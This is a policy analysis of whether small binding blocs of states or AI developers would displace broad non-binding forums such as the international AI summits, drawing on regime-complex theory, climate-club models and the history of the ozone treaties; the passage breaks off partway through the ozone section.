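# Binding and non-binding forums in international AI governance

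## What counts as binding, which forums exist, and how relevance can be measured

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and meetings through which governments, and increasingly companies, try to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence. Most of it is voluntary. The best-known part is the series of AI summits held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva will host the summit in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a closing declaration at New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments. Three later endorsements brought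 the total to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*.

Frontier AI means models at or near the highest current level of capability, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. If a few states or a few frontier developers accepted legally binding rules on frontier AI, they might do their real business in private and leave an annual summit of some ninety governments as a ceremony. The summit might also gain, because the small group would need a place to explain its rules to everybody else and to recruit. Whether the summit would still matter depends partly on what "binding" and "matter" mean, and people use both words loosely.

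### Treaties, declarations, pledges and domestic laws

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. Its parties must carry it out in good faith, even where it conflicts with their domestic law. A treaty usually binds a state only once the state has ratified it (given its final consent) and the treaty has entered into force, which can be long after the state signs. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In November, China became the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

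A political declaration is also an agreement between states, but its participants do not intend to create legal duties. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on such texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the drafting committee's provisional definition: a written agreement among states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Whether a text is binding depends on the participants' common intention, whatever its title. For example, the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding as a treaty in a dispute between Somalia and Kenya. An express clause that a text is not binding is "normally sufficient", in the committee's wording, but may not be if other provisions contradict it, such as a clause on settling legal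 disputes. The New Delhi declaration is clearly non-binding, since the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

Company pledges fall outside both categories. Companies cannot make treaties with one another, and the Commission excluded private entities from its topic. A pledge has legal force only where domestic law provides it. Six technology executives signed an accord on AI safety at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Companies could instead sign a contract that a court or arbitrator would enforce.

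A domestic law can also have effects abroad. It does not bind foreign states, but a legislature with a large market can set terms for every firm that wants to sell there, without the agreement of foreign governments. The EU AI Act applies to companies that place AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as models with "systemic risk".

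A binding agreement is one that its parties are legally obliged to keep, such as a treaty in force or an enforceable contract. A non-binding forum is a meeting or body whose statements and pledges create no legal duty. A binding bloc is a smaller group of states or developers that has accepted binding rules the wider group has not.

### Legal force, precision and enforcement

It is tempting to picture a single scale with vague promises at one end and strict, enforced law at the other. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, broke that scale into three properties, each of which can be high or low whatever the level of the others:

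- obligation: whether a rule legally binds those who accept it
- precision: how clearly the rule sets out the conduct it requires, allows or forbids
- delegation: how much authority a third party, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

Delegation is the closest most international agreements come to enforcement. Where no court has authority, a state harmed by a breach must respond on its own, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions or suspending aid, and international law requires its response to be proportionate.

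Scoring each property as high or low gives eight combinations, and Abbott and colleagues found real examples of every one. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a treaty, but it states most of its substantive commitments in general terms that encourage more than they instruct, and it sets up no independent authority to apply them. The governments that adopted the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, made fairly precise commitments but ruled out legal force, specifying that nobody could register the text with the UN as a treaty. Agenda 21, the plan that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, is also non-binding and even more detailed.

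Drafters can also weaken a treaty obligation through its wording. Parties to the UN climate convention must act to limit emissions, but only after considering their national priorities and circumstances. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The White House accord shows that a voluntary pledge can be specific. Its signatories promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. An outsider could find out whether a company has appointed such a committee. The text is less specific about what the auditor must do. It names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so two companies could both keep the pledge with audits of very different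 rigour.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalisation. If "highly legalised" already meant "widely obeyed", nobody could investigate whether legal form makes states more likely to obey. They also left open whether the distinction between binding and non-binding texts makes much practical difference where delegation is weak, noting only that the care states take over wording suggests they believe it does. This report also needs to separate legal form from effect. A bloc's rules may fully bind its members, but whether those rules leave a broad forum's influence intact or remove it is an empirical question.

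### The main forums and agreements in December 2026

Scholefield and colleagues describe existing AI institutions as a regime complex, a term for overlapping institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the fullest recent survey and covers developments up to mid-2025. Since then, governments have signed the Shanghai agreement, and the UN has held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance, which took place in Geneva in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

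| Forum or agreement | Members or participants | Legal status | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | 91 countries and organisations behind the New Delhi declaration | Non-binding | Benefits and risks of AI | Construction World |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI governance | UN member states, with other participants | Non-binding | AI governance in general | Swissinfo |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | All UNESCO member states at its adoption in 2021 | Non-binding | Ethics | Natorski |
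| OECD Recommendation on AI | 47 adherents in 2024, nine of them from outside the OECD | Non-binding | Principles for AI in economies and societies | Natorski |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7, with a Friends Group of 54 states and the EU | Non-binding principles and code of conduct | Developers of advanced AI | Natorski |
| REAIM summits | Delegations from about 80 countries | Non-binding | Military AI | Natorski |
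| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | 58 states at the end of 2024 | Non-binding | Military AI and autonomy | Natorski |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open to all states | Treaty; binds ratifying states once in force | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Natorski |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Treaty; China the first to approve it | Cooperation and capacity building | EconoTimes |
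| EU AI Act | EU member states; foreign firms selling there | Binding EU law | AI on the European market | Scholefield and colleagues |
| White House accord | Six technology companies and the US president | Voluntary | Safety controls and audits | Hindustan Times |

Natorski observes that only governments sign the summits' final declarations. At Seoul, leaders and ministers adopted their own texts, and technology companies made a separate business pledge.

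A body can also be founded on a treaty without producing anything binding. The UN Charter is a treaty, but the General Assembly has no formal power to legislate, and its declarations are not law by themselves. The Shanghai organisation may turn out to be similar. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists tasks including exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research projects. A state could do all of these without accepting any limit on its own AI development.

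The table contains no agreement among states to limit the training of frontier models. Any claim about how a bloc of states with such an agreement would affect the summits is therefore a forecast that has to rest largely on theory and on evidence from other fields.

### Five measures of relevance

A forum's relevance is how much it affects what states and developers do. There are five kinds of evidence of this: who attends and at what rank, whether participants make new commitments there first, whether they refer to the forum when changing their conduct, whether outsiders try to join, and what staff and money it has.

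Attendance is the easiest measure of relevance to observe, but also the easiest to misread. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists the leaders of India, Brazil, France and Spain as attending the New Delhi summit, along with the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States sent the director of the White House science office. One participant described the Chinese presence as "almost nonexistent", but the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, so the low turnout may not reflect China's view of it. A fall in the rank of delegates over several meetings is better evidence of declining relevance than one small delegation.

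New commitments should be recorded by where they first appear, since a forum where governments repeat what they settled elsewhere is useful for little besides publicity. The six executives made their 2026 safety pledge at the White House, almost nine months before the next summit. One such case proves little, because companies under pressure may not want to wait for a summit. If frontier developers kept making their new promises elsewhere, that would count against the summits' relevance.

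Changes in conduct are the closest measure of relevance, but they are the hardest to establish. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which does not affect drivers who would have driven at 50 anyway. Similarly, a company may comply with a summit text without having changed anything because of it. Better evidence would be a law or company policy that cites the text, together with some sign that the government or company had planned to act otherwise. Non-binding declarations can shape expectations for years before governments turn them into customary law or a treaty, so an early measurement may be too low.

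The number of outsiders seeking to join a forum is also an imperfect measure of its relevance. The three late endorsements of the New Delhi declaration show some interest, but endorsing it required almost nothing of the newcomers. Applications are stronger evidence when applicants must give something up to join, or would lose something by staying out, such as access to members' chips, models or markets. The loss from staying out is called the exclusion cost, and for a summit declaration it is close to zero. Refusals can also be informative. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the Paris text in 2025, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought its wording had no consequences at all.

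A forum's staff and money are one sign of its influence. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that the Swiss government expects the summit to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. These are one host's resources for one event, whereas an organisation with its own headquarters can keep officials at work between meetings. Even a well-funded secretariat may have no influence, however. When the measures conflict, conduct deserves the most weight, because the other four are only signs of influence.

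### Displacement, decline and division of labour

Displacement is a forum's loss of relevance because another agreement or body has taken over its work. The word "because" is the difficult part.

Fourteen states and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it grew to 29 members. In 2024 it moved closer to the OECD, whose work on AI was already linked to its own. Natorski attributes the partnership's decline to French and Canadian dominance of its organisation, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate. On this account, the partnership was already weak when the OECD took it in, so the 2024 move alone is poor evidence that the OECD displaced it.

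In a division of labour, both bodies keep their work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added precise rules to the ozone regime, supplementing the Vienna Convention without abolishing it. Some AI bodies are making similar arrangements. Klerk.ru reports that the Shanghai organisation will treat the UN as its central platform. The Geneva summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunication agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence of how the bodies will behave later, because founders of a new institution have good reason to promise that it will not compete with the old ones.

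In a hypothetical case, eight states bring a treaty on audits of frontier training into force in 2029. The treaty displaces the AI summits if, over the next two years, the states' ministers stop attending the summits, new testing standards appear first at the treaty's meetings, and other governments begin to copy those standards instead of the summits' texts. If the ministers had been attending less often since 2027, while hosts struggled to find money, the summits were in decline before the treaty existed, although attendance figures from 2029 onwards could look exactly the same. If the ministers keep attending and the summits still produce agreements on skills and access to AI, the two bodies have divided the work, even though the summits have lost one subject.

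A treaty may help end a forum that was already failing, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each cause contributed. Comparing the forum with similar ones that had no competing treaty can help, if any exist.

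## What theory says about small binding groups and broad forums

Political scientists have several theories about what happens when a new institution takes up a subject that another already covers, and they disagree about how often the new one takes over. Economists have used formal models to study the narrower question of when governments will voluntarily join a binding agreement and remain in it. Most of this work concerns trade and the environment, where the penalties and the number of players differ from those in AI.

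### Institutions that share a subject

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the idea of a regime complex in a study of the international rules on seeds, plant samples and genes. Five sets of institutions covered this subject, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Convention on Biological Diversity. None had legal priority over the others.

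In 1983 the FAO's members declared plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind, open to everyone. The United States wanted patents and similar rights instead, and pursued them in the trade talks that created the WTO, where it could offer access to its market in return. Developing countries pressed for a share of the profits through the biodiversity convention, where environment ministries led the negotiations. Raustiala and Victor use the term "forum shopping" for this search for a favourable venue. They also found governments trying to force a renegotiation by writing a rule in one body that clashed with a rule in another, which they call "strategic inconsistency".

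The WTO may have carried more political weight than the other bodies, but it did not take over their work. When the biodiversity convention came into conflict with the international gene banks in the 1990s, the FAO did little until the main parties had worked out a solution, and its members then adopted a new treaty in 2002. An observer in the mid-1990s could easily have concluded that other bodies had displaced the FAO, so a few quiet years do not prove that a forum has been displaced.

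Raustiala and Victor also noticed that broad negotiations with a public deadline usually ended in agreement even when governments disagreed, because no government could hold up so many other issues. The resulting texts were general enough to hide the disagreement. Specialised bodies agreed quickly when the main parties shared core interests, but otherwise were under less pressure to agree. The AI summits have fixed dates and long agendas, so their declarations would probably be vague whether or not a binding bloc existed elsewhere.

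Keohane and Victor (2010) argue in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that governments build one comprehensive institution only when essentially all the most powerful actors have similar interests across a broad subject. They expect a regime complex to form and last where interests differ. One reason is that a subject may contain several problems that need different solutions. In climate policy, cutting emissions has little in common with restraining geoengineering, where the difficulty is that one country might too easily act alone. Another reason is that states with similar interests may supply benefits to one another and see no point in reopening the deal for everybody. Governments also resist replacing an arrangement they have already put effort into, even if it performs only passably.

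AI governance has the same mix of problems. Limits on frontier training would directly affect only a handful of states now, but almost every government has an interest in AI skills and access. By Keohane and Victor's reasoning, a single institution is unlikely to cover both.

A small group is not necessarily important. The United States founded the six-country Asia Pacific Partnership as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. But parts of the Bush administration opposed any climate policy, and Keohane and Victor report that few people found the promised benefits credible. The administration soon decided that six countries were too few and gathered a forum of 16 major emitters.

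A broad forum can also become less an authority over its whole subject and more a coordinator of many initiatives, which is how *Linkage in Global Climate Governance* (2015) treats the UN climate convention. An AI summit that took this role would produce few new commitments of its own, but it might still affect conduct by spreading rules that a smaller group had written.

Companies' own rules may similarly build on public ones. Green's *Order out of Chaos* (2013) used network analysis and found that public rules on managing carbon anchored private ones. If frontier developers behaved the same way, a compact among them would build on government texts instead of replacing them. This requires public rules detailed enough to build on, and the summit declarations mostly lack that detail.

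### Groups that change the choices of outsiders

Coexistence is less certain when the founders of a new group want to change the old institution. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call it competitive regime creation when a dissatisfied coalition sets up a new institution to challenge an existing one. For example, Germany and several other governments promoted the International Renewable Energy Agency because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewables. The older agency survived. A coalition with a credible alternative may get the existing body to change, so founding a rival can make a broad forum more active. An AI bloc has reason to compete with the summits if its founders consider them useless, but not if they only want stricter rules among themselves.

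Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains why states sometimes join an institution that they wish did not exist. Gruber attributed this to "go-it-alone power", which a group has when it can profit from cooperating without the other states. When the group goes ahead, it removes the status quo that the outsiders preferred. They can join or stay out, but they can't return to the earlier situation. In one of Gruber's cases, North American free trade, the United States and Canada first agreed to free their trade with each other. Mexico then risked losing exports and investment by staying out, and its government sought a deal too.

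On this theory, a long queue of applicants shows that states would be worse off staying out, not that they approve of the rules. A bloc whose members controlled most of the world's advanced chips might have go-it-alone power over other states, but strict rules would not give a bloc that power if it had nothing outsiders needed.

Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that binding and non-binding rules on the same subject complement each other mainly when powerful states agree on who should benefit and who should bear the burdens. Many scholars had treated such rules as complements, with a declaration helping states reach a treaty or filling in its details later. When powerful states disagree, each side may use the rules it likes to weaken the rules it dislikes. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union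 over genetically modified crops. WTO law gave legal weight to the voluntary food standards of a UN body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, and governments then argued over those standards much as they would over a treaty. Raustiala and Victor describe a related struggle over a treaty on the safety of modified organisms, in which negotiators put massive effort into one clause meant to protect WTO rules.

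The same thing could happen to the AI summits. If a binding bloc copied its definition of a dangerous capability from a summit text, delegates at the next summit would have good reason to fight over the wording. The summit would become more relevant, but its participants would find it harder to agree.

Each of these theories rests on a few closely studied cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often displacement occurs. Gruber's argument also assumes a group whose members already gain by cooperating, even if no one else joins. When the purpose is to limit a danger that everyone shares, the main difficulty is creating such a group.

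### Why binding groups stay small or ask for little

The main obstacle is free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost, while the benefit spreads across the world. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, put this in a formula. If countries differ only in size, a country acting alone will choose this carbon price (a charge per ton of carbon dioxide):

carbon price = country's share of world output × global damage per ton

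A country with a tenth of the world economy counts only a tenth of the damage from its emissions when it sets its carbon price. With ten equal countries, the average carbon price would therefore be 10% of the efficient price. Nordhaus estimates about 12% for the actual sizes of national economies.

With only two equal countries, each would bear 50% of the harm, so the problem is milder where a few large players would suffer most of it. This is somewhat encouraging for an agreement between the largest AI powers, but less so for companies. A frontier developer bears a much smaller share of any worldwide harm than its home country does, so on this reasoning it has less reason to restrain itself, unless customers, courts or regulators make it pay.

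Forming a group helps at first, because each member takes account of the damage its emissions do to the others. But as the group grows, each member has to cut more, and so saves more by leaving. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a group of four, each member cuts 4 units, because it counts the benefit to all four, and pays 8. The members' 16 units and the outsiders' 6 make 22, so each member ends up with 22 − 8 = 14. If one member leaves, the remaining three cut only 3 units each, and the world total falls to 16. The country that left pays 0.5 and ends up with 15.5, so it does better by leaving. In a group of two, a member gets 10 by staying and 9.5 by leaving, and in a group of three it gets 11.5 either way.

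Nordhaus found more generally that, for identical countries with costs and damages of this form, the only stable groups have two or three members, regardless of how many countries there are or how serious the damage is. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) similarly concluded from two models that when many countries share a resource and no third party can enforce their agreement, the agreement achieves little more than they would achieve separately.

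Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that cooperation is often harder where states have the most to gain from it, because only stiff penalties will stop countries from leaving the work to others. Such penalties usually also hurt the countries that impose them, and a threat won't deter countries if members are unwilling to carry it out.

The standard reply from game theory is that patient players who expect to meet again can sustain almost any bargain, because each can punish the others later. Barrett objects that real governments renegotiate. After a breach, the injured parties may prefer to restore the deal than punish the breach, and a government tempted to cheat can foresee this. Two players can still sustain full cooperation, but three or more may not be able to. A treaty between the United States and China alone would thus have a theoretical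 advantage over a bloc of eight or ten states, although it would not cover developers in other countries.

The record of treaty compliance looks better than this theory suggests. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, among others, found that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, weak administrations or uncontrollable social and economic change, and recommended technical help, transparency and better procedures for disputes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to make, so they may comply because they chose treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that still plays few wrong notes after the school has cut its rehearsals, which may be because it has chosen easier music.

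Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If one breaks the agreement, both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that lowers tariffs by 5%. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

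The US-Soviet arms agreement SALT II seems to fit this account. Its limits matched what the two sides had already planned and allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues admit that later arms treaties, such as START, required much deeper cuts without strong enforcement. They are unsure how to count these treaties, since the Soviet Union's collapse would have changed military plans even without them.

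Perfect compliance with an AI bloc's rules would therefore not by itself show that the rules had changed members' behavior, since they might only require what members were already doing. In that case, other governments would have little reason to abandon a summit for the bloc.

Barrett adds that a state has to comply with a treaty only while it remains a party, and most treaties let it leave. In his view, deterring departures is the harder task. The worst a cheating member can credibly do is behave like an outsider, so a penalty large enough to keep it from leaving will also deter it from cheating, provided the other members notice the cheating.

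### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Nordhaus's remedy is a club, a group whose members share a benefit that they can easily deny to others. Members of his proposed climate club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. To test the idea, he built a model, C-DICE, that divides the world into 15 regions and uses data on output, emissions and trade from around 2011. He examined 44 combinations of carbon price (12.50, 25, 50 or 100 dollars per ton) and tariff (from zero to 10%). For each, he searched for a stable membership, in which no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

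He gives the United States as an example, assuming that the other high-income countries have already joined and the carbon price is $25.

| Tariff on non-members | US result as a member | US result as a non-member | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

*Billions of 2011 dollars a year. Source: Nordhaus.*

Without a tariff, the United States does better outside the group, where it spends $0.3 billion a year on emission cuts instead of $11.9 billion and still benefits from other countries' cuts. With a 4% tariff, it loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins, because it can then charge the tariff on countries that stay out.

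No region joined the club in any run without a tariff. When Nordhaus started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol and no penalties, the group collapsed every time. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or more was enough for full or nearly full participation. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to come close to its target. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. At this price, compliance was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. The penalty for staying out was also small because few members charged it. Six of the 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff had no stable membership, and the model cycled between groups of similar size.

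These results depend on generous assumptions. Nordhaus assumes that governments would amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and that each would pursue only its national economic interest. He describes the exercise as more an extended example than a proposal, and warns of the danger to open trade.

The penalty may not carry over to AI. A small tariff can profit the country that charges it, so the members of Nordhaus's club have an incentive to carry out their threat. A country that refuses to sell chips or access to its models gives up revenue. Barrett's doubts about credibility therefore apply more strongly to AI, unless governments want to restrict those sales anyway for security reasons.

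### An illustration: when does an outsider join?

The numbers below are an illustration and do not estimate anything about AI. Suppose that a state or developer joins an agreement when

m + p × s ≥ c

The actor joins once coverage, s, reaches (c − m)/p. Coverage is the share of the regulated activity already inside the agreement, from 0 to 1. The cost of complying is c, and the actor's own safety gain from joining is m. The exclusion cost at full coverage, p, is what an outsider would lose if everybody else were inside.

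Let c be 5, m be 1 and p be 10. The threshold is 4/10, or 40%. At 30% coverage, joining is worth 1 + 3 = 4, which is less than the cost of 5, so the actor stays out. At 50% coverage, joining is worth 6, so the actor joins. If all actors are alike, a group below 40% will lose the members it has, while a group above 40% will grow, because each new member raises the value of joining for the rest. Barrett describes this pattern in treaties with trade sanctions, where each state prefers to take part if enough others do.

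If p is 4 and the rest is unchanged, the threshold becomes 4/4, or 100%. The actor would join only after everyone else had, so no smaller group can lead it to join. If p is below 4, the actor never joins.

The founders must make the same calculation before there is any coverage to help them, so they need a different motive, such as an unusually high m. Keohane and Victor list some possibilities from other fields: a first mover may profit from a new technology, and a measure may bring enough local benefit to justify it, as when cuts in soot reduce local air pollution. Coverage depends on how much activity the member states host, so two states that host most frontier training could pass the 40% mark alone, while ninety states that host none would add nothing to s.

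Stricter rules raise the threshold. If c rises from 5 to 9 and p is 10, the agreement needs 80% coverage before the actor will join, and if c is 12, no coverage is enough. This is what happened to Nordhaus's club at $100 per ton. A bloc with a third of the activity could start with weaker rules. If c is 4, the threshold is 30% and the bloc can grow. C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* observes that regimes generally become broader and deeper as their parties gain confidence in one another. But a bloc that starts with weak rules may keep them, and then Downs and colleagues' objection applies.

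### Secret cheating, rival blocs and side payments

The rule above assumes that every member complies, but an actor could join to avoid exclusion and then secretly break the bloc's rules. Suppose that cheating saves the full cost of 5, and that a member caught cheating loses access worth 10 at full coverage. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 50%. At 60% coverage the loss is only 6, so the chance of detection must be at least 83% to deter cheating. A small bloc therefore needs better verification than a large one.

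Detecting violations is only useful if somebody responds. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, under which Japan built warships well over their announced size. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics hindered a response to those that officials knew about or suspected. AI has one advantage here, because training requires computing power, a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues note that these features make computing power possible to detect, measure and withhold, and they expect verification to require international cooperation because the supply chain is global.

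Rival blocs reduce what an outsider loses by being excluded. If another supplier can make up 60% of that loss, p falls from 10 to 4 and the threshold rises from 40% to 100%. Nordhaus's model does not cover this case because it allows only one club. He chose this partly because a single climate treaty seemed more natural and partly because allowing several competing groups would have raised the number of possible combinations from 32,768 to about a trillion. His finding that small tariffs attract many members is therefore weak evidence about a world with two rival AI blocs.

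Members could also pay reluctant outsiders to join. In the example with p at 10, a payment worth 2 would lower the threshold from 40% to 20%. At Kyoto, Russia and almost all developing countries refused to accept measures to limit emissions without some kind of payment, according to Keohane and Victor. But payments give members something new to disagree about. Nordhaus imagines three regions that share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can agree on a split of 110, 110 and 80 instead, and any new split can be overturned in the same way. Barrett thinks payments do little to increase how much cooperation members can enforce, though they can make it fairer to threaten poor countries with sanctions.

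### Six conditions for displacement

A small binding bloc can displace a broad forum only if it can grow or hold its position and also does the forum's work. A bloc could attract every outsider and still not displace the forum, if its members kept attending the forum for other purposes. The theories and models imply six conditions for displacement.

1. Coverage: the members account for enough of the regulated activity to pass the joining threshold. Counting countries is misleading, because a few may host most of the activity.
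2. Exclusion cost: outsiders lose something valuable by staying out, and the members are willing to withhold it even when this costs them money.
3. Verification: members can detect serious cheating and will respond to it. Otherwise the bloc may have many members and little effect on conduct.
4. Overlap of subject: the bloc deals with the same questions as the broad forum.
5. Openness to new members: outsiders have a realistic way in. If they do not, the broad forum remains the only place where they can take part, and it may even gain support from them.
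6. No rival bloc: outsiders can't get the same benefits from a competing group. Where two blocs exist, a broad forum may be the only place where both sides meet.

The conditions affect one another. A rival bloc reduces what states lose by being excluded, and a bloc that refuses new members encourages the excluded states to form one. Strict entry requirements protect the quality of the rules but slow the growth of coverage.

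Overlap probably best separates displacement from a division of labour, since even a large and well-enforced agreement gives states no reason to end a forum with different tasks. Openness is the least certain condition, because a closed group of very powerful states could settle the main questions among themselves and leave the broad forum with little to decide. None of the six conditions has a known numerical threshold for AI, and the 40% in the illustration follows from invented numbers.

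### Is fragmentation harmful?

A binding bloc that does not displace the other forums would add one more institution to AI governance. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised governance with fragmented governance. They argued that a central body would have more political weight than scattered ones. It would also save governments from duplicating work and sending delegates to many meetings, which matters most to states with few diplomats. But a central body takes a long time to set up, may adapt too slowly for a fast-moving technology, and has to choose between demanding rules and wide membership. They concluded that whether centralising is better depends on how the institution is designed, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

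The plant genetics case supports part of this worry about scattered bodies. Governments with market power moved the subject to a forum that suited them, and negotiators spent years reconciling rules that different ministries of the same governments had written. Yet developing countries also sought out forums that suited them, and a single body dominated by the countries with the largest markets might have given them less.

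In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) make the best-known case for having several institutions instead of one. They argue that a regime complex can adapt more easily than any comprehensive regime governments would realistically accept, provided it meets certain standards. Their earlier draft lists these as coherence, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (roughly, the soundness of the knowledge behind the rules). But they saw little reason to expect the climate complex to cut emissions fast enough to keep warming below two degrees.

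Other scholars recommend deliberately dividing a problem. Keohane and Victor (2013), in *The Transnational Politics of Energy*, favour small groups of the relevant countries, with commitments that fit national interests as far as possible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, proposes separate but linked climate agreements, because the trade restrictions needed to enforce a single large treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. An AI equivalent might put chip security and model testing in different agreements, each with its own members and penalties.

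For AI, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and treats 2025 as the year global coherence stopped being a realistic aim. It points to incompatible rules in the EU, China, US states and dozens of countries, and predicts that the important decisions will be made where AI is used, such as in banks, hospitals and city governments. This is persuasive for those uses. Hospitals in different countries can follow different rules without endangering each other, and the main cost falls on companies that sell to both. But the article covers only the adoption of AI and sets aside chips and data centres, which a bloc on frontier training would regulate.

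Differences between rules are more dangerous where harm crosses borders. Scholefield and colleagues point out that competition could then lead states to neglect safety. In the proposals they review, the suggested thresholds for regulating a training run range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. If two blocs chose thresholds that far apart, a developer under the looser rules could train, without oversight, models that the stricter bloc would want to inspect.

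Putting everyone in one forum would not stop countries from relying on the efforts of others if its commitments remained voluntary. Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020) criticizes the Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris accord for allowing this despite very wide participation in the negotiations.

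## Treaties that started small and became the main agreement

In at least three fields (ozone protection, world trade and antipersonnel landmines), a limited group of states adopted strict rules that most of the world later accepted. The ozone group restricted trade with outsiders and later paid developing countries to join. In trade, the two largest markets ended their earlier commitments to any country that refused the new rules. The opponents of landmines had almost nothing to withhold, so they relied on public pressure.

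Each of the older arrangements was based on a treaty, so none was strictly a non-binding forum. They resemble the AI summits more in their general wording, or their reliance on consensus, than in their legal form.

### The ozone layer: a general treaty and then a strict one

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) might destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used these cheap, safe chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. Governments' first agreement, a 1977 UN plan, covered only research, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Talks on limiting CFCs began in 1981 and moved slowly. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans and proposed international controls that would start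 with the same products. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 did not resolve this dispute. The Centre for International Law's text of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* requires parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer and cooperate on research according to their means and capabilities, but sets no limit on any chemical. However, Article 8 allows the parties to adopt protocols, which are separate treaties under the convention with their own obligations.

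Negotiators immediately resumed work on binding controls. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years if it had the right incentives. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

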